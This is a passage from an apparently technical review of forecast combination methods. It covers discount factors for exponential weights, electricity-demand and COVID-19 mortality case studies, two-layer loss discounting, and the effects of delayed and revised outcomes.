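| ML-Poly combination of the column | 14.4 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 11.9 |

Combining all 28 models with ML-Poly gave an error of 10.9, about 1% of the average load. The best single model had an error of 11.2, so combining reduced the error by 3%. Letting the linear model adapt had already halved its error, from 22.8 to 11.2.

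The 3% figure understates the combination's advantage, because nobody could have been sure of picking the best model beforehand. De Vilmarest and Goude note that the faster drift did best in the competition but not on earlier data. Someone who had chosen the GAM with the drift tuned before 2020 would have had an error of 15.3. Using the combination did not require knowing which model or drift speed would work. Regret bounds guarantee this kind of protection, and there was enough data here for it to matter.

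In the French lockdown, including the break in the Kalman filter cut its error by 19% in the first month. But ten months after March 2020, a single break followed by constant behaviour described demand poorly, and adding the break to a filter without drift made the forecasts much worse for three of the four types of model. Allowing the effects to keep drifting worked better, presumably because demand had kept changing along with restrictions and habits.

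De Vilmarest and Goude chose the 18 models in their submission from an initial 72, at each step adding the one that most reduced the combination's error over the previous month. The error fell sharply as the first few models were added, then rose slowly once there were too many. Two of the 18 turned out to have a bug that had reduced them to simple autoregressions, and the team replaced them after a week.

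They then kept changing the procedure by hand in response to the latest results. They averaged in a simple benchmark for two days and dropped it because it did badly. On 8 February they abandoned the combination for a single model that had been by far the best over the previous week, and they returned to the combination the next day. Their final error was 10.84, and they calculate that it would have been 10.51 if they had left the original procedure alone. They concluded that they should have trusted the combination.

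These changes made the forecasts about 3% worse, which is similar to the gain from combining models instead of using the best single one. Thirty days is a short test, so the difference could be partly luck. But the test is a rare record of what people do when they can check recent accuracy every morning. In this case, a week of good results was too little evidence for putting all the weight on one model.

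### Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

Most epidemic forecasters had the additional problem of having no track record. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) uses data from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of US deaths from academic and industry teams. It covers 36 teams and 52 series, for the national total, the 50 states and the District of Columbia. About half the teams used compartmental models, which track how people move between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered. Others used statistical models, simulations or deep learning.

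Each team forecast the cumulative number of deaths one to four weeks ahead as a probability distribution, described by 23 quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the number that deaths had a 5% chance of staying below. One way to combine the distributions is to average each quantile across teams.

The simple average is vulnerable to extreme forecasts. If five teams put the same quantile at 100, 110, 120, 130 and 540 deaths, the average is 200 and the median is 120. Taylor and Taylor therefore compared the average with the median and with several kinds of trimming:

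- Symmetric trimming drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest.
- Exterior trimming drops the lowest lower bounds and the highest upper bounds of the teams' intervals. It makes the combined interval narrower, which helps if teams are underconfident.
- Interior trimming drops the highest lower bounds and the lowest upper bounds. It makes the interval wider, which helps if teams are overconfident.

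The simple average performed well for the series with the most deaths. For series with few or moderate deaths, the median and some kinds of trimming were more accurate, possibly because a model that wrongly predicts an outbreak in a state with few deaths can be off by a large multiple, which distorts the average. Only two teams supplied forecasts for every series throughout the period, and neither was as accurate as the better combinations.

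Taylor and Taylor did not try weights based on past accuracy, so their results are not evidence against such weights. They left them out partly because teams joined at different times, missed weeks or covered only some states, so few had records for the same series and dates. A team that joined after a difficult month would look better on past accuracy than one that had forecast through it. Taylor and Taylor also cite the concern that relative accuracy may not be stable.

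The study provides less evidence than its number of forecast errors suggests. It covers 16 weekly rounds of forecasts, from late April to early August 2020. By the last round, at most 15 earlier rounds could have produced an error for a one-week forecast, and at most 12 for a four-week forecast. The four-week periods overlap, and only three complete ones fit before the last round without sharing a week. Pooling across 52 series gives many more errors, but they are not independent, because states often share the same surprises, such as a national change in behaviour or testing, and the national total is the sum of the other series.

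The median and trimming reduce the influence of a forecast that is far from the others today, whereas exponential weights reduce the influence of a forecaster who was wrong in the past. The median and trimming can therefore work from the first week of a crisis. However, they would also discard the forecast of a team that alone foresaw a change, and they would limit the influence of a forecast like GAM Saturday, which was useful because it differed from the rest.

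### How many outcomes arrive in time

The three settings differ most in how much a combiner could learn before conditions changed again. The electricity figures in the table are counts of outcomes for one half-hour of the day, because Obst and colleagues modelled each half-hour separately.

| Forecast | New outcome | Outcomes in the period studied | Half-life with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's GDP | Every quarter | 4 in 2020 | 20 months |
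| US deaths, one week ahead | Every week | Up to 15 from late April to early August 2020 | 6.6 weeks |
| French electricity demand | Every day | 31 in the first month of the test, 84 by 7 June | 6.6 days |

Lowering δ would shorten the 20-month half-life for GDP, but it would not increase the number of outcomes available for setting the weights. By the time forecasters could see from the second-quarter errors which models were failing, only one quarter with large errors remained, and different models failed in that quarter.

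Frequent data do not remove the initial delay. On the first morning of the lockdown, French forecasters had no more crisis errors to learn from than Singapore's forecasters had in the second quarter of 2020. Outside information helped them at that point: the date of the lockdown, Italy's experience and the guess that every day would look like a Saturday. But one day is about 3% of the first month, whereas one quarter is 25% of the year. A combination that badly misses the first outcome of a crisis can recover over the following weeks if outcomes arrive daily, while in quarterly data that single miss can decide the result for the whole sample.

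## Can the right discount factor be known in advance?

A forecaster has to choose a discount factor before a crisis, without the hindsight that usually lets a researcher find one that would have made exponential weights work well. The best value also varies widely. When Bernaciak and Griffin applied dynamic model averaging to several problems, the best δ they tried was 0.6 in a simulation with sudden shifts (a half-life of 1.4 periods), 0.8 or 0.9 for monthly exchange rates (3 to 7 months) and 0.95 for quarterly US inflation (more than 3 years).

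A forecaster can set the discount factor δ to a conventional value, tune it on past data, put a prior distribution on it, or run several values at once and shift weight among them.

### Conventional and tuned values

A conventional discount factor such as 0.95, which Clark and McCracken used, keeps hindsight out of a backtest, but it may suit the problem badly. In Bernaciak and Griffin's simulation, 0.95 gave a mean log score of −0.70, compared with −0.49 for 0.6. Higher scores are better, and the difference of 0.21 means that the forecasts using 0.6 typically gave the outcome 23% more probability density.

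To tune δ, the forecaster runs the combination on past data with each candidate value and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The chosen value can depend on whether those data include a crisis. In the earlier example with financial frictions, model A is slightly better than model B for 60 calm quarters, and B is then much better for six crisis quarters. With exponential weights on log scores and a learning rate of 1, a δ of 0.99 beats a δ of 0.7 by a total of 1.6 over the calm quarters, but loses to it by 3.2 over the crisis quarters. The forecaster would therefore pick 0.99 when tuning just before the crisis and 0.7 when tuning on the full sample after it.

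Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change*, showed when tuning the discount rate works. They discount old data within a model, not the losses of forecasters. For each candidate rate, they forecast every past value from the values before it, then choose the rate with the smallest mean squared error. As the sample grows, the forecast with the chosen rate becomes as accurate as the one with the best fixed rate, whether the mean of the series is constant, drifts, follows a trend or has shifted once fairly recently. The tuned rates also performed well on 97 US macroeconomic series.

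Their theory also shows that a short memory can be best even when the series is stable. If the series is persistent enough, its latest values help predict the next one. For a series in which each value keeps 70% of the previous value's deviation from the mean, exponential weights reduced the MSFE by 33% relative to the plain historical mean. The same could happen with forecasters' losses. If a forecaster's good quarters come in runs, tuning may favour a low δ even though the forecaster's long-run accuracy never changes. A low tuned δ is therefore weak evidence of a regime shift.

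Giraitis and colleagues also note that when regimes recur, data from an earlier period of the current regime may be more useful than recent data from a different one. No discount factor can give the older data more weight, because the influence of past losses always falls with age.

### A prior on the discount rate

van Eijk and Ghosh let the data determine the discount rate together with the weights. They combined analysts' forecasts of quarterly revenue for 23 large technology companies, using the previous 12 quarters to forecast each of the 24 quarters from 2018 to 2023. Their discount rate λ could take any value between 0 and 1 with equal prior probability, so δ, which is exp(−λ), could range from 1 down to 0.37.

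This prior strongly favours fast forgetting, with half of its probability on half-lives below 1.4 quarters and only a tenth on half-lives above 6.9 quarters. The posterior mean of λ was nevertheless only 0.10, with the most likely value close to zero, and van Eijk and Ghosh concluded that the evidence for discounting was weak. But the 12-quarter window had already dropped data older than three years, so the result shows only that there was little reason to forget faster within those three years.

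The measure of success was how often the combination came closer to actual revenue than the equal-weight consensus of all analysts. The Bayesian method did so 62.7% of the time. A method that chose weights to maximise this success rate directly reached 71.9% without discounting, but its rate fell steadily to 65.2% as λ rose to 1.

The weights themselves may have contributed little to these gains over equal weights. Both methods usually gave the analysts nearly equal weights. In a forecast for Cisco, the Bayesian weights on ten analysts ranged from 0.095 to 0.104. The method also included an intercept, which raised that forecast by about 0.8%, so most of the advantage probably came from correcting the analysts' shared tendency to underestimate revenue. A success rate also ignores the size of the errors, so a method could narrowly beat equal weights in most quarters and still have a higher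 MSFE.

### Weights on the discount factors

Bernaciak and Griffin's loss discounting framework avoids committing to one speed. Attolico's second layer of weights, which combined forecasts made with different learning rates, follows a similar idea. In its two-layer form, the framework works as follows:

1. For each δ in a grid, discount the models' past log scores, turn the totals into exponential weights and combine the models' forecasts. A grid of 12 values produces 12 combined forecasts.
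2. When the outcome arrives, score each combined forecast by the logarithm of the density it gave to the outcome.
3. Discount these scores with a single top-level δ and turn them into exponential weights on the 12 combined forecasts.
4. Average the combined forecasts with these weights.

The result is still a weighted average of the original models. Each model's final weight is the average of its weights under the different values of δ, weighted by the top-level weights.

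The next table shows the method applied to the example with 60 calm quarters, using a grid of two values, 0.99 and 0.7, and a top-level δ of 0.95.

| Crisis quarter | B's weight, δ = 0.99 | B's weight, δ = 0.7 | Top-level weight on δ = 0.7 | B's final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 2nd | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| 3rd | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4th | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
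| 6th | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

B's final weight rises faster than it would under a fixed mixture, because the top level is also moving toward the faster δ. Over the six quarters, the two-layer method gains 4.7 in log score over A alone, compared with 2.4 for δ = 0.99 and 5.6 for δ = 0.7. At the end of the calm, it loses 0.014 a quarter relative to A, about a third of what δ = 0.7 loses. The results are very close to those for a single δ of 0.95 in the earlier table, although neither value in the grid is near 0.95.

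### Simulated shifts

Bernaciak and Griffin tested the framework on a simulated series of about 2,000 periods whose level switches between −1, 0 and 1. Some regimes last 10 periods and others 400. Each of the twenty forecasters uses the true model of the series except for the level, which it fixes at its own value between −2 and 2. No forecaster has the right level throughout, but in every regime at least one has a level close to the true one.

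Bernaciak and Griffin used the first 250 observations to choose the remaining discount factor. With this choice, two layers had a mean log score of −0.42 and a single layer had −0.50. They tuned several competing methods on the whole sample, and the best of these scored −0.52.

Undiscounted Bayesian averaging's score of −4.34 exaggerates the value of discounting, because dynamic model averaging with δ = 1 also does not discount and scored −0.80. The difference apparently comes from the small constant, here 10⁻²⁰, that dynamic model averaging adds to every weight. After a long regime, the forecaster that is right in the next one can have a weight far below 10⁻²⁰. Its weight may then take about as long to recover as the old regime lasted, but adding the constant shortens this to about ten periods after a shift of 1.

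The table compares the two-layer method with a single layer at several discount factors. For the two-layer method, the first column gives the top-level δ. The exchange-rate results are for the larger of two sets of models.

| δ | Simulation, one layer | Simulation, two layers | Exchange rates, one layer | Exchange rates, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.70 | −0.43 | 22.07 | 22.30 |
| 0.9 | −0.63 | −0.42 | 22.17 | 22.36 |
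| 0.8 | −0.54 | −0.42 | 22.22 | 22.37 |
| 0.7 | −0.50 | −0.42 | 22.18 | 22.35 |

The two-layer method did better in every row and depended much less on the choice of δ, but its top level must also discount past performance. With a top-level δ of 1, two layers scored −0.49 in the simulation, the same as the best single δ, and 22.17 for exchange rates, slightly below it. This is consistent with the regret bounds, which imply that undiscounted weights perform about as well as the best fixed candidate, in this case the best fixed δ. To do better than every fixed δ, the combination must be able to shift weight between values of δ repeatedly.

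### Exchange rates and inflation

For exchange rates, Bernaciak and Griffin combined 32 or 2,048 models of monthly movements in the major currencies against the dollar. The data run from 1989 to 2020, with the first ten years reserved for training. The log scores are for all the exchange rates jointly, so a forecast scoring 22.37 gave the whole set of outcomes about 16% more probability density in a typical month than one scoring 22.22.

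With 32 models, the best two-layer score was 22.16 and the best single-layer score was 22.11. Choosing the top-level δ from the training years alone gave 22.15, so most of the advantage did not depend on hindsight. The two-layer method shifted toward low discount factors when currency markets were volatile and toward values near 1 when they were calm.

The simple average did badly, scoring 21.71 with 32 models and 20.82 with 2,048. The second score is well below the 21.77 of a random walk, which treats currency movements as unpredictable. Both sets included every combination of certain model settings, with no screening for accuracy, so the result fits the earlier finding that the simple average does better with forecasts that someone has already screened.

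The framework had no such success with quarterly US inflation. Bernaciak and Griffin combined four models and evaluated 100 quarters of forecasts. The two-layer method had mean log scores of −0.03 to −0.04, about the same as a single layer and the simple average. An average of the two or three models with the best recent scores reached −0.01. A Bayesian method whose weights need not be positive or sum to one reached 0.06. In six quarters, its central forecast was higher than those of all four models, which is impossible with an ordinary weighted average. Bernaciak and Griffin also found that the fast-moving weights sometimes gave a single model too much weight just before it did badly.

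The method seems to work better when shifts are frequent and there are many models to choose from. In the simulation, the level changed about 20 times, and after each change a different forecaster became clearly best. The four inflation models often missed in the same direction, so there was much less to gain from changing the weights quickly.

### A slow and a fast weighter

Lee and colleagues' AdapTS system combines two models' forecasts using a simpler mixture of a long and a short memory. It updates its weights every 200 time steps. The slow weighter uses the losses from all past updates, and the fast weighter uses only those from the last five, which cover about six weeks of hourly data or about ten days of 15-minute data.

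The slow weighter helps keep the combination stable, because one unusual stretch hardly affects a long record. The fast weighter lets the combination respond when the ranking of the two models changes. Lee and colleagues report that using both weighters was more accurate than using either alone.

They fixed the learning rate at 0.5 and the fast memory at five updates before running the experiments and used the same values for every dataset. This is closer to what a forecaster can do than choosing the best settings afterwards. Updating more often than every 200 steps generally improved the forecasts, though it took more computing time.

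The third set of weights, which divides the influence between the two weighters, does not discount past losses, so in principle it could shift too far toward the slow weighter during a long calm. That takes a long time at this learning rate. Some of the hourly series allow about 87 updates, and if the slow weighter's loss were 0.01 lower at every one, the fast weighter would still have a weight of 0.39 at the end. With a much longer record or larger differences in loss, the fast weighter could have almost no weight left when a break came.

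### Moving the choice up a level

Adaptive discounting still requires choosing a discount factor, but at a higher level, where the choice usually matters less. In the table above, changing a single δ from 0.95 to 0.7 changed the simulation score by 0.20, while the same change to the top-level δ changed it by 0.01. For exchange rates, the gap between the best and worst scores fell from 0.15 with a single δ to 0.07 with adaptive discounting.

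The forecaster could add a third layer to weight different values of the top-level δ, then a fourth, and so on. Bernaciak and Griffin prove that the choice of top-level δ eventually stops affecting the weights. Each new layer averages the weights from the layer below, so a model's new weight lies between its lowest and highest weights there. This range shrinks to a single value as layers are added. With enough layers to reach this limit, the score was −0.41 in the simulation and 22.35 for exchange rates with the larger set of models, close to the best two-layer results.

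The limit removes one choice, but the forecaster still has to choose the grid of discount factors, the loss, the learning rate and any minimum weight. The weights also converge to a value that depends on the grid and may not suit the next crisis. A combination can switch to faster forgetting only after faster forgetting has begun to produce better forecasts.

### Outcomes that arrive late

A forecasting method can learn only from outcomes that have arrived. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied this limit for forecasters that users cannot retrain. They combined three forecasts: the original, a version with a correction learned once from training data, and a version with a correction that keeps learning. They used exponential weights with a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting. In the main tests,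 each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, and they updated the weights with its loss only after all 96 outcomes were known.

The aim was to avoid making the original forecast much worse. Across seven datasets with four forecasting models each, or 28 pairs, the combination lowered the MSFE in 25 pairs, by up to 11.5%, and never raised it by more than 0.15%. Equal weights improved 24 pairs but made one 9.1% worse, because a harmful correction kept a third of the weight. The correction learned once improved all 28 pairs, but its average gain was smaller, at 2.2% against 4.0%.

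The delay makes the starting weights important. In one test with two forecasts, the combination started with equal weights, so half the weight stayed on a harmful correction until the first losses arrived. It ended 5.8% worse than the original forecast. Kim and colleagues solved this by first running the weights on earlier data they had set aside. But when they doubled the horizon to 192 steps, the earlier data for one pair were too short to train the correction properly. The starting weights wrongly favoured the correction, and the combination ended 23% worse. Most of the added error came before losses arrived and corrected the weights.

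Faster adaptation did not solve the problem. A fixed-share rule that moved 1% of the weight each time reduced the average improvement by 1.4 percentage points. Another method, which tunes its own learning rates, matched exponential weights when electricity data arrived promptly but did worse when they arrived 30 days late. It reacted strongly to the newest data it had, which were already out of date.

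Forecasters that change quickly cause a related problem. Kim and colleagues added a fourth forecast from a model that kept retraining itself, so its past losses came from earlier versions of the model. In the worst-affected pair, the combination became 1.2% worse than the original forecast. Slowing the model's learning tenfold removed the harm, but they chose that speed after seeing the test results.

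### Outcomes that change later

Some outcomes are published quickly and later revised. Suppose the first estimate of GDP growth is 2.0%, and two forecasters had predicted 1.5% and 3.0%. The first forecaster looks more accurate. If the statistical office later revises growth to 2.8%, the second forecaster was much closer, and weights based on the first estimate will have shifted toward the wrong forecaster.

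Kim and colleagues measured how revisions affected official day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones. The grid operators publish provisional demand within an hour and settled figures up to three months later. The table shows the change in MSFE relative to the official forecast, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Zone | Average revision | Learn and score on provisional | Learn on provisional, score on settled | Learn on settled after 30 days, score on settled |
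|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 0.6% | −57.3% | −53.2% | −46.9% |
| Portugal | 2.2% | −2.4% | −0.1% | −9.2% |
| Croatia | 2.6% | −0.3% | −0.6% | −15.7% |
| Belgium | 3.2% | −0.1% | +0.2% | −6.5% |
| Denmark | 3.9% | −0.5% | +0.4% | −11.2% |
| Germany | 5.9% | −25.0% | −25.0% | −43.7% |
| Italy | 9.4% | −10.1% | +6.2% | −50.2% |

The combination improved accuracy in all seven zones when measured against the provisional figures, but in only four against the settled ones. In Italy, a 10% improvement became a 6% deterioration. The forecasts were all fitted to provisional demand, so they shared an error relative to the settled figures, and weights that sum to one cannot remove a shared error.

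Waiting 30 days for the settled figures restored the improvement everywhere. Much of this gain came from the corrections, which, unlike the weights, can adjust for the difference in level between the two sets of figures. In Italy, simply multiplying the official forecast by the past ratio of settled to provisional demand at each hour reduced the MSFE by 82%. The same adjustment raised the MSFE by 33% in Hungary and 66% in Denmark, where the ratio was less reliable. If the settled figures had arrived immediately, the improvement would have been 18 percentage points larger in Italy, 9 in Germany and 6 in Hungary.

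The outcome of a year-ahead GDP forecast takes much longer than thirty days to arrive. Suppose that the forecasts in the example with two discount factors are made a year ahead and that each outcome becomes known at the end of its quarter. The forecasts for the first four crisis quarters are then made before any crisis outcome is known, so B's weight stays at 0.15 in all four. It rises to 0.37 in the fifth quarter and 0.62 in the sixth, when the crisis ends. The total gain over using A alone falls from 4.7 to 2.4, while equal weights, which do not depend on outcomes, gain 4.2.
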